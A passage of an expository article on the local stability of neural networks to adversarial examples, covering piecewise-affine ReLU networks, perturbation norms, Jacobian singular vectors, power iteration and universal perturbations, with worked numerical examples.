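# Local stability of neural networks to adversarial examples: linearised and low-rank analysis

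## What it means for a network to be unstable at an input

The local stability of a neural network describes how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes these weights on example data until the function turns inputs such as photographs or sensor readings into useful outputs such as labels or forecasts. Many trained networks are accurate on ordinary inputs but unstable. A change too small for a person to see, or smaller than the noise of the measuring instrument, can produce a very different output. Researchers call an input with such a change an adversarial example, though the instability exists whether or not an attacker exploits it. *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Rim, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which studies a network that forecasts tsunami waves, uses the term for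 any input and perturbation that expose an instability in a trained model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly, including one of a school bus, and searched for slight changes to the pixels that would change the label to "ostrich". According to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), people could not tell some of the altered images from the originals, and networks with different designs or training data often misclassified the same altered image. Softmax regression, a much simpler model that computes class scores with a single linear map, had the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause.

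Computer-security researchers had found the phenomenon slightly earlier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) changed a malicious input step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score fastest, until the classifier passed it as harmless. In one demonstration they altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7. They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of about 6 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. In another demonstration, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file almost always got it past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade. Their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the search had little slope to follow. The search worked better when the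 researchers added a term that drew it towards legitimate files, so a failed search is weak evidence that a network is stable. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, dates the earliest work in the field to 2004.

### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a feedforward network as a chain of affine maps with an activation function between them. An affine map x ↦ Wx + b multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The activation function acts on each entry separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

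A toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs is enough to illustrate most of the ideas:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = 30 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 30

At the input x = (4, 3) the ReLUs receive 7 and 1, and the output is (7, 0). Both numbers stay positive for nearby inputs, so the max signs have no effect there and the network reduces to the affine map y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = 30x₁ − 30x₂ − 30. At (3, 4) the second ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, so near that input the network is a different affine map, with y₂ constant at −30.

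The same argument works for a network of any size. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write it as a matrix product. A ReLU that is on multiplies its input by 1, and a ReLU that is off multiplies its input by 0. The ReLUs of layer ℓ therefore act as a diagonal matrix Σ_ℓ of ones and zeros. If one leaves out the constants b for simplicity, the whole network with L layers becomes

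F = W_L Σ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Σ₁ W₁.

The matrix F depends on x only through those ones and zeros. As long as no unit switches on or off, F stays the same and the network is exactly affine.

*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) calls the list of units that are on and off an activation pattern, and the set of all inputs with the same pattern a linear region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) explains that each hidden unit restricts the region to one side of a boundary, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces and has flat sides. In the toy network, the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ cut the plane into four linear regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several competing definitions of a linear region, some of which merge neighbouring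 regions if the network computes the same affine function on both.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) extends the piecewise affine property from plain ReLU networks to those with leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero), to those with max-pooling layers (which keep the largest value in each group) and to residual networks (in which some connections skip layers). Smooth activation functions produce no affine regions, so a linear map only approximates networks that use them.

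### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ changes the network's input from x to x + δ. A norm measures the size of the perturbation as a single number, and the budget ε is the largest size that a test allows. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The perturbation (3, −4) has ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4.

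With two entries the norms are close, but for large inputs they are not. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each of the n entries may change by up to ε. If every entry changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

√(ε² + ε² + ⋯ + ε²) = √n · ε.

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784, so √n ε = 28ε. The tsunami network of Rim and colleagues takes 92,160 input numbers, so the factor √n is about 304.

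Because of these factors, a budget that is small in one norm can be large in another. Johnson and Rim use MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and give the ℓ2 norm of an image as about 9.2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 1.4, which is 15% of the image's norm. The conventional ℓ∞ budget for MNIST, 0.3, permits up to 8.4, or 91%. An ℓ2 budget of 1 allows a single pixel to go from black to white, provided the others stay unchanged.

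Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √n. The average was about 0.0065 for AlexNet, a large network for photographs, and the famous invisible perturbations were to photographs. For small networks on MNIST, the average was about 0.06, which amounts to an ℓ2 change of about 1.7, nearly a fifth of the norm of a digit image.

### How a matrix amplifies a change

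The Jacobian J of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At (4, 3) the toy network has

J = [1, 1; 30, −30],

where the semicolon separates the rows: a small rise in x₁ raises y₁ at rate 1 and y₂ at rate 30. As long as x + δ stays in the same linear region as x, the change in the output is exactly Jδ. To linearise a network at x is to use this fixed map in place of the network, inside the region or beyond it.

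Some directions of δ produce much larger changes than others, and the singular value decomposition finds them. Any matrix sends some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. The factors are the singular values, and the input and output directions are the singular vectors. In the toy network at (4, 3), a step of length 1 along (1, −1)/√2 changes the output by 30√2 ≈ 42.4, the larger singular value of J, and a step of length 1 along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by √2 ≈ 1.41, the smaller one.

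The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The Jacobian has rank 2 at (4, 3). At (3, 4), one ReLU is off and the Jacobian is [1, 1; 0, 0], which has rank 1, so a small step along (1, −1) does not change the output.

A larger perturbation may cross into other regions. One can then split the straight path from x to x + δ at the boundaries and add up the output changes piece by piece, as *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) does for a single layer. Each piece amplifies the input change by at most the largest singular value of its region. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a stated neighbourhood of an input. For a neighbourhood of radius 0.025, it is 42.4 around (4, 3) and 1.41 around (3, 4).

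Large networks have too many regions to check one by one, so Szegedy and colleagues used a cruder bound, the product of the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. The bound is valid everywhere because a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. In the toy network the product is √2 × 30 ≈ 42.4, which is exact at (4, 3) and thirty times too high at (3, 4). A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large one does not prove they exist. Rim and colleagues also object that the bound is the same for the network and for the linear map left after deleting every ReLU, so it cannot be used to distinguish an instability that depends on the input from one that does not.

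### The instability ratio

Rim and colleagues compare relative changes. They call a network f unstable at x if some perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖ satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≥ C · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

for a large constant C. The instability ratio is the relative output change divided by the relative input change, and the definition asks whether it can reach C within the budget. For the tsunami network they set ε = 0.005 and C = 20 and measure both sides in the ℓ2 norm. The network is then unstable at an input if a 0.5% change in the measurements causes a change of more than 10% in the forecast wave.

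The toy network fails this test at (4, 3). The input has norm 5, so the budget is 0.025, and the output has norm 7. A step of 0.025 along (1, −1)/√2 changes the output by 1.06, or 15%, which is 30 times the relative change in the input. A step of the same length along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 0.5%, the same as the relative change in the input. One bad direction is enough to make the network unstable at an input, and random noise will usually miss that direction when the input has thousands of entries. At (3, 4), the largest output change within the budget is about 0.1%, so the same network is stable there.

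Strictly, the inequality also covers smaller perturbations, such as a 0.1% input change that moves the output by 2%. This makes no difference inside a linear region, because the ratio of output change to input change along a given direction does not depend on step length.

How large C should be is a judgement. Johnson and Rim, describing the same tsunami case two years later, give the threshold as a 30% change in the output, not 10%. (Their printed condition compares the threshold with the size of the perturbed output instead of the size of the change. An output that had not moved would satisfy it, so they presumably mean the change.)

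The usual test for a classifier is simpler. The network produces a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Johnson and Rim count x + δ as an adversarial example if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖ and the predicted class changes from correct to incorrect. Rim and colleagues intend their ratio to cover classifiers too, by treating the label as an integer, but that seems awkward because the numbering of classes is arbitrary, and a change from class 1 to class 9 is no worse than a change from 8 to 9.

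### Choices to make before a test

A relative budget allows the same percentage change in faint and strong signals, but the size of that change depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. For example, 0.5% of 290 kelvin is 1.45 degrees, but 0.5% of the same temperature in Celsius, about 17 °C, is less than 0.1 degrees. Relative output changes have a similar problem near zero, since a few millimetres of water will change a forecast of an almost flat sea by a huge percentage. An absolute budget in physical units avoids both problems but must be chosen separately for each kind of input.

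The norm should be chosen to suit the changes that can plausibly happen to the input. Biggio and colleagues were concerned with attackers, so they used distance to represent the attacker's effort. For PDF files, they counted added keywords and allowed no removals, because removing an object can corrupt the file. For sensor noise, a norm that reflects the error's total energy, such as ℓ2, is a natural choice.

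Results can depend heavily on the norm and the budget, so a claim that a network is robust means little unless it states both. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Johnson and Rim trained an ordinary MNIST classifier that was right on 99.48% of unaltered test images. Its adversarial accuracy was 99.17% under a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.01, 17.54% under a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.15, and zero under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 is larger than the relative ℓ2 budget of 0.15, because it permits an ℓ2 change of 4.2 rather than about 1.4.

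Instability at an input can be measured through the output change, the loss or the logit margin. The output change ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ can be computed without knowing the right answer and suits regression. The loss, which training minimises, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and most attacks are designed to raise it. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, so it measures how close a classifier is to changing its prediction. Closing a margin of m requires an output change of at least m/√2 in the ℓ2 norm, which is enough when the top score falls by m/2 and the runner-up rises by m/2. This minimum is about 0.14 for a margin of 0.2 and 5.7 for a margin of 8.

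These measures can conflict. Adding 10 to every logit changes the output a lot but leaves the class probabilities, the loss and the label unchanged. Johnson and Rim acknowledge this gap in their method, since the directions in which a network amplifies perturbations most need not be those that raise the loss.

### When a large output change is an error

Nothing so far involves the truth. Let g be the real relation that the network f should reproduce. By the triangle inequality,

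error at x + δ ≥ (change in f) − (change in g) − (error at x).

If the network's output moves by 10%, the true answer moves by 0.5%, and the network was 3% off to begin with, then its error at the perturbed input is at least 6.5%. But if the true answer also moves by 10%, the inequality no longer implies any error. For example, if the toy network models a quantity that really does rise by 30 for each unit of x₁ − x₂, then its 15% response at (4, 3) is correct, and a smoother network would get the change wrong.

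The assumption that g is stable is easy to accept for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a tiny perturbation cannot change the category of the object in the picture, and a bus with slightly different pixels is still a bus. In physical problems, the assumption needs to be justified. Rim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the tsunami waveform is generally a stable function of the earthquake and of the ground motion it causes. They add that a 0.5% change is well within the noise of real measurements, so a forecast that changes by more than 10% as a result is responding to noise. The same argument would not apply to a chaotic system, where nearly identical starting states lead to different outcomes.

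## Computing the worst direction from the Jacobian

The toy network has only two inputs, so its worst direction is easy to see in its weights, but the tsunami network has far too many inputs for that. The simplest way to calculate its worst direction is to linearise the network at the input and solve for the perturbation that changes the linear map's output the most.

### The first-order estimate

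For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

so the output changes by about Jδ. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive J one layer at a time. If a small change δ enters a layer with weights W, the change that leaves the layer is about DWδ, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at each unit. After L layers,

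J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁.

For a ReLU network, the matrices D hold the ones and zeros of the activation pattern, and the estimate is exact inside a linear region. Outside that region, or with smooth activation functions, its error grows with the perturbation. Balda and colleagues point out that if J sends δ to zero, any change in the output comes from higher-order terms, which the estimate leaves out.

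### The worst perturbation of a given length

Suppose that the budget and the output change are both in the ℓ2 norm. Write the perturbation as a combination of the right singular vectors, which are the perpendicular input directions: δ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ⋯. The Jacobian sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖Jδ‖² = σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + ⋯.

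The budget limits a₁² + a₂² + ⋯ to ε². The output change is largest when the whole budget goes to the direction with the largest singular value, σ₁. The worst perturbation is therefore εv₁ or −εv₁. The linear estimate of the size of the output change is σ₁ε for both, but the real network may respond differently to them, so it is worth trying both.

This gives a quick version of Rim and colleagues' stability test. To first order, the largest instability ratio at x is σ₁‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. With their threshold of C = 20, an input is unstable if σ₁ is at least 20‖f(x)‖/‖x‖.

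For a numerical example, take an input at which the Jacobian is

J = [3, 4; 0, 5]

and a budget of ε = 0.1. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ = [9, 12; 12, 41], where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so σ₁ ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ ≈ 2.24. The eigenvector for 45 is v₁ = (1, 3)/√10. J sends it to (15, 15)/√10, which has length 6.71. The worst perturbation is then about (0.032, 0.095), and it changes the output by 0.671. A perturbation of the same length in the perpendicular direction, (3, −1)/√10, changes the output by only 0.224.

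A random direction shares the budget among the singular vectors, so that with n inputs each aᵢ² is ε²/n on average. The root-mean-square output change is

ε √((σ₁² + σ₂² + ⋯)/n),

which is 0.1 × √(50/2) = 0.5 in the example. The worst case is only 1.34 times as large, because there are just two inputs. If a network had 3,072 inputs and a single nonzero singular value, the worst case would be √3072 ≈ 55 times the root-mean-square change.

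### Other norms

A network with a single output has a Jacobian with one row, the gradient g, and the output changes by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ⋯. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation moves each entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the output. This perturbation is ε · sign(g), and it changes the output by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + ⋯). For the first output of the example, g = (3, 4), so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.7. An ℓ2 budget of the same size allows a change of 0.5, by a step along g. An ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, allows 0.4, with the whole budget on the second input. For every ℓp budget with p greater than 1, Balda and colleagues give a formula in which δᵢ is proportional to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1), where q = p/(p − 1).

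The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how large a perturbation must be to change a label. Let m be the gap between the highest class score and another class's score, and let g be the gradient of that gap. In the linear estimate, closing the gap under an ℓ∞ budget requires ε to be at least m divided by |g₁| + |g₂| + ⋯. Balda and colleagues calculated this minimum for the class with the second-highest score and averaged it over the test images for four classifiers. The average was 0.061 and 0.034 for two networks trained on MNIST, and 0.004 and 0.002 for two trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. An iterative attack called DeepFool needed budgets of 0.164, 0.076, 0.018 and 0.010 to fool the same networks on more than 99% of images. The two measures rank the networks identically. The attack budgets are two to five times as large, which is unsurprising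 because an average will be smaller than a budget that covers nearly every image.

With several outputs, and the output change still measured in the ℓ2 norm, the difficulty of the problem depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst perturbation changes only the input whose column of J is longest, which for an image means changing a single pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst perturbation lies at a corner of the box of allowed changes, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. Balda and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The 2 × 2 example has only four corners, and opposite corners change the output by the same amount, so one can check them by hand.

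| Budget of 0.1 | Worst perturbation | Output change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.640 |
| ℓ2 | (0.032, 0.095) | 0.671 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.860 |

The ℓ∞ figure is the largest because the corner (0.1, 0.1) has an ℓ2 length of 0.141. J amplifies it by 6.08 per unit of ℓ2 length, which is less than σ₁.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, treat all these cases as one problem. A (p,q)-singular vector of J is the δ that maximises the ℓq norm of Jδ for a fixed ℓp norm of δ, and the ordinary top singular vector is the case p = q = 2. With one output and p = ∞, the solution is the sign of the gradient. (They print p = 1 for that case, but the solution they give belongs to p = ∞.)

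### Power iteration

The Jacobian has one entry for every input-output pair, which is often too many to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets needed the Jacobians of an early layer of VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, for 64 photographs, and storing them all would have taken about 30 terabytes.

One can find the top singular vector without forming J, by multiplying vectors by J and Jᵀ. Both products take little compute. The Jacobian-vector product Jv is the rate at which the output changes along a direction v. One can approximate it by running the network at x and at x + hv, for a small h, and dividing the difference between the outputs by h. The vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu is the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + ⋯, so a single backward pass computes it, as in training.

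Power iteration alternates the two products:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute z = Jv.
3. Compute w = Jᵀz.
4. Replace v with w/‖w‖ and return to step 2, stopping when ‖Jv‖ settles.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *JIVE*, explain why this works. Multiplying by J scales the part of v along each vᵢ by σᵢ and maps it to the output direction uᵢ. Multiplying by Jᵀ scales it by σᵢ again and maps it back to vᵢ. Each full round multiplies each part by σᵢ², so the part along v₁ grows relative to the others.

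Two rounds on the 2 × 2 example, starting from (1, 0), go as follows.

| Round | v | Jv | ‖Jv‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 4) | 6.40 |
| 2 | (0.351, 0.936) | (4.80, 4.68) | 6.70 |

The exact worst direction is v₁ = (0.316, 0.949), with σ₁ = 6.71. The starting vector's v₂ component is three times as large as its v₁ component. Each round divides this ratio by σ₁²/σ₂² = 9, so it falls to 1/3 after one round and 1/27 after two. When the two largest singular values are nearly equal, the direction converges slowly, but the size of the output change converges much sooner because both directions change the output by almost the same amount.

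The running value of ‖Jv‖ cannot exceed σ₁, so an iteration that stops early underestimates the worst case and makes the network look more stable than it is. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), for example, uses 10 rounds of power iteration per estimate to analyse models that apply the same computation repeatedly. Of 1,100 estimates, 98.6% met the convergence criterion, a relative change in σ₁ below 10⁻³.

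A second check in the same work compares ‖Jᵀu‖ with the estimate of σ₁, where u is Jv scaled to length 1. The two are equal if v is a singular vector, and otherwise ‖Jᵀu‖ is larger. They agreed to within 1.3% throughout, so another iteration would have turned v by at most about 9 degrees. This check does not distinguish the top singular vector from a lower one. In the 2 × 2 example, (3, −1)/√10 passes it exactly, even though it is the least harmful direction. With a random start, the iteration is very unlikely to get stuck there.

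Zhang and colleagues measured time and memory use on FLUX.1-schnell, a large image generator. A forward pass took 0.307 seconds, a Jacobian-vector product by finite differences took 2.01 times as long, and a full round with JᵀJ took 4.24 times as long. Memory use rose from 22.3 to 35.4 gigabytes. At that rate, ten rounds take about 13 seconds.

They also tried a method that takes less computation. It multiplies by J alone, which is possible only if the network has the same number of inputs and outputs. This method was less accurate, and the 2 × 2 example shows one way it can fail. Repeated multiplication by J leads to the eigenvector (2, 1)/√5, which J stretches by a factor of 5, instead of to v₁, which J stretches by a factor of 6.71.

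For other norms, Khrulkov and Oseledets use a generalised power method due to the mathematician David Boyd. Each round replaces δ with

ψ_p′(Jᵀ ψ_q(Jδ))

and rescales it to the budget. Here ψ_r replaces each entry z with sign(z)|z|^(r−1), and 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. For an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 output change, a round reduces to taking the signs of JᵀJδ. Starting from (0.1, 0) in the example, JᵀJδ is (0.9, 1.2), so the method reaches the worst corner, (0.1, 0.1), in one round. In larger problems it can stop at a corner that is not the worst.

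### Finding several directions

The top singular vector, v₁, is enough to determine how much damage a perturbation can do, but filtering the input or understanding what a network is sensitive to may require every direction that does substantial damage. To find the top k directions, one can run power iteration on k vectors at once, making them perpendicular again after each round so that they do not all converge to v₁.

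Randomised singular value decomposition is a closely related method that finds k directions by first multiplying J by slightly more than k random vectors. The resulting vectors lie mostly along the output directions that J amplifies most. The method makes these vectors perpendicular to one another, multiplies each by Jᵀ, and computes the singular value decomposition of the small matrix that results. If the singular values fall off slowly, extra rounds of multiplication by Jᵀ and J improve the accuracy. Finding ten directions with five spare vectors and two extra rounds requires 15 × 6 = 90 products with J or Jᵀ, whereas building a 3,072 × 3,072 Jacobian one row at a time requires 3,072. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) compares a randomised calculation with an exact one and reports that accuracy was maintained, though it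 used 20 rounds and the Jacobian with respect to the weights instead of the inputs.

Keeping only the first k singular vectors alters the predicted output change by at most σₖ₊₁ε. A few vectors are therefore enough if the singular values quickly fall below the largest acceptable output change divided by ε. In the 2 × 2 example, if a change of 0.3 in the forecast is acceptable at ε = 0.1, only the one singular value above 3 matters.

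The Jacobian of a ten-class classifier's logits has ten rows, so it has at most ten nonzero singular values. The speed of decay is more interesting in networks with many outputs and in hidden layers. For a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian of its internal representation are significantly above zero. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares four image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The singular values fall rapidly in CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, but Barlow Twins has a nearly flat spectrum, so no small set of directions accounts for most of its sensitivity.

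The same work summarises a spectrum by its effective rank, a participation ratio whose usual form is (σ₁ + σ₂ + ⋯)²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + ⋯). This ratio equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the 2 × 2 example it is 80/50 = 1.6.

Training may itself concentrate the spectrum. In an experiment in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026), training a ten-layer network with 64 units per layer strongly changed only the largest singular values. The task was artificial and linear, with rank 10, so it is unclear how far this result applies to networks trained on photographs or forecasts.

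*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that what it calls the detached Jacobian of language models has very low rank. This matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian in that it treats some input-dependent factors as constants, and it reproduces the model's output at one input. Because those factors change with the input, the singular vectors of the detached Jacobian need not be the worst perturbations.

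### Loss gradients and singular vectors

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient of the loss instead of a singular vector. The two are closely related. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input as

Jᵀg = σ₁(u₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·g)v₂ + ⋯.

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors. The weight of each vector depends on how strongly the network amplifies it and how much the resulting output change affects the loss. If σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values and u₁·g is not close to zero, the gradient points nearly along v₁.

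But u₁·g can be zero. Suppose the two outputs in the 2 × 2 example are the logits of a two-class classifier. The worst ℓ2 perturbation raises both logits by 0.474, so it changes neither the margin nor the label. A step of 0.1 along the gradient of the margin, (3, −1), changes the margin by 0.316, even though J amplifies that direction least. One could avoid the problem in this example by computing the singular vectors of the map from the inputs to the difference between the logits, since changes common to both logits cancel. With more classes, the leading direction might still change the gap between two classes whose logits are both far below the largest.

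For regression, the natural quantity to maximise is the squared output change, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖². In the linear approximation, its gradient with respect to δ is 2JᵀJδ, so each step of projected gradient descent is similar to a round of power iteration. The gradient is zero at δ = 0, which is another reason to start from a random vector.

### One perturbation for many images

Perturbing a photograph along a singular vector of the Jacobian computed at another photograph does not necessarily make the classifier mislabel it. But in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found barely visible perturbations that each make a classifier mislabel most natural images. Khrulkov and Oseledets set out to compute such perturbations from singular vectors.

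They chose a hidden layer and assumed that a large disturbance there would change the predicted label. They then stacked the layer's Jacobians for 64 photographs into one tall matrix and ran the generalised power method on it to search for a single perturbation δ that disturbs the layer across all 64 photographs together. They limited δ to an ℓ∞ norm of 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and measured the disturbance with the ℓ10 norm, a smoother substitute for ℓ∞.

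The tests used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The fooling rate is the share of photographs whose predicted label changes. The best perturbation for each network had a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on the similar VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, a deeper residual network. Using the ℓ5 norm instead raised the rate for VGG-19 to about 63%.

The method needs few photographs. With 16, it fooled VGG-19 on 56% of images. A run with 32 photographs and 30 rounds was estimated to take about a minute and fool the network on roughly 60%. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took about ten minutes on the same hardware to reach 20% with 128 photographs. It needs around 3,000 photographs to reach about 60%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later added a limit on the number of pixels that the perturbation may change.

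These experiments support the idea that a linear calculation can find perturbations that work on real networks, even with changes of 10 grey levels, but they give less support to the idea that the top singular value of a hidden layer measures robustness. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values roughly correspond to fooling rates across networks, with VGG-19 having the largest singular values, then VGG-16, then ResNet50. But at all four layers they tabulate for both VGG networks, VGG-16's singular value is 1.5 to 2 times VGG-19's, even though VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate. Within VGG-16, the singular value rises from 1,166 at the earliest of these layers to 6,283 at the latest, while the fooling rate falls from 52% to 50%.

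Such comparisons are unreliable because the singular values at a hidden layer depend on how the weights are scaled. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the singular values at the first of these layers ten times larger. This rescaling does not change the singular values of the final output's Jacobian.

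The perturbations also transfer between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for VGG-16's own. It also fooled ResNet50 on 47%, compared with 44% for ResNet50's own. This suggests that disturbing a hidden layer is not the same as changing the label, since otherwise a network's own perturbation should fool it at least as often as one computed for another network. Khrulkov and Oseledets offer a plausible explanation for the transfer, which is that many of the perturbations look like patterns of edges, and most image classifiers detect edges in their early layers.

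### Singular values inside residual networks

A residual network consists of many units, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) computed the singular values of the individual units in two such networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10. They also tracked where perturbations grow as they pass through the network.

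The Jacobian of a unit is D(I + J_R), where I is the identity matrix, J_R is the Jacobian of the correction and D contains the slopes of the ReLUs. Except in the units that shrink the image, many of the singular values were 1 because the skip connection passes the input along unchanged. Multiplying the skip connection by a constant moved these singular values from 1 to that constant. A smaller but substantial number were above 1, so each unit amplifies some directions. Most units had high rank, so a few singular vectors could not have described them.

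By contrast, whole stages of the network, made of 9 or 18 units in a row, had no plateau and a few very large singular values. Modest amplification can compound to produce such large values if successive units stretch the same direction. For example, 18 units that each stretch it by a factor of 1.2 stretch it by a factor of about 27 in total.

They then compared adversarial perturbations, computed from the sign of the loss gradient, with random perturbations of the same size. Both kinds mostly grew in the first two stages, the adversarial ones faster. In the third stage the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end, even though the units there have fewer singular values above 1 than the earlier units. This happened because, by the last unit, the adversarial perturbation had lined up much more closely with the top singular vector than it had elsewhere,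 and the random perturbation had not. Counting the singular values above 1 is therefore a poor measure of stability on its own.

The singular values barely differed between images, which is surprising if some inputs are much less stable than others. Images may differ more in the directions of the singular vectors than in the singular values, or small differences in each unit may add up over the whole network. The published plots show spectra for only five images and perturbations for ten, so the sample could also have been too small to include rare unstable inputs.

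### Recent uses

Some generative models transform random noise into an image step by step, and the complete transformation has a Jacobian. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, studied one such model trained on CIFAR-10. Its endpoint Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and they found the leading singular vectors by randomised singular value decomposition, without building the matrix.

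They then changed the starting noise by a vector of length 0.55, about 1% of the noise's typical length. In random directions, the change left the generated images almost identical. Along the first three singular vectors, it altered the shape of an aeroplane or the front of a car, but the pictures still looked like aeroplanes and cars. Later singular vectors had weaker effects. They present pictures as evidence but not the singular values, which would show how much the amplification differed.

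Sensitivity is useful in this setting because a generator that ignored its noise would produce the same picture every time. Zhang and colleagues use this sensitivity to get more varied images from FLUX.1-schnell. They estimate four leading directions with ten rounds of iteration, then add a random combination of them, of length 12, to starting noise of length about 256. On 504 standard prompts, the average pixel distance between images made from the same prompt rose from 324 to 458, but an automatic quality score fell from 0.668 to 0.602. Weather forecasters similarly use leading singular vectors to choose varied starting points for forecasts.

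Neuroscientists have used singular vectors to compare networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, examined networks that predict brain responses to photographs. For each network, they computed the Jacobian of 50 predicted responses with respect to the pixels. The networks predicted the brain data about equally well, but the top singular vectors of different ordinary networks were almost perpendicular. Networks trained on adversarial examples shared more of their sensitive directions.

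Differences in the calculations could explain the apparent conflict between this result and the transfer that Khrulkov and Oseledets found between VGG-19 and ResNet50. A singular vector computed for one photograph can depend on quirks of a particular network. Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked 64 photographs at an early layer, which favours directions that disturb features common to many images, and other networks are likely to rely on those features too.

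## Searching for the worst perturbation with gradient steps

The Jacobian at an input describes the network only near that input. A larger perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off, which may change the most damaging direction. A gradient search accounts for this by recalculating the gradient after each step, while keeping the total perturbation within the allowed size.

A single linearisation can miss large output changes, as the toy network shows. At (3, 3.1), the network's second ReLU is off and the Jacobian is [1, 1; 0, 0]. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the linear estimate of the largest output change is 0.28, from a step along (1, 1)/√2. But a step of 0.2 along (1, −1)/√2 crosses the line x₁ = x₂ and switches the second ReLU on, which changes the output by 5.5.

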